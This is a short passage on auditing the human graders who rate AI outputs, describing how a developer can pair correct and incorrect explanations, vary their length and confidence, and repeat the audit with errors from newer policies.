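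If graders only choose between two outputs, the developer can pair a correct explanation with an incorrect one and count how often graders choose the incorrect one. In each pair, the incorrect explanation should be longer for some graders and shorter for others, and likewise more confident for some and less confident for others.

Errors a developer inserts by hand may be easier to catch than those a policy makes. Experts could instead collect and verify real errors from the current policy, then edit only the length and wording of the explanations containing them. After further training, the developer should repeat the audit with errors from the new policy, because graders who catch the old errors may miss the new ones.
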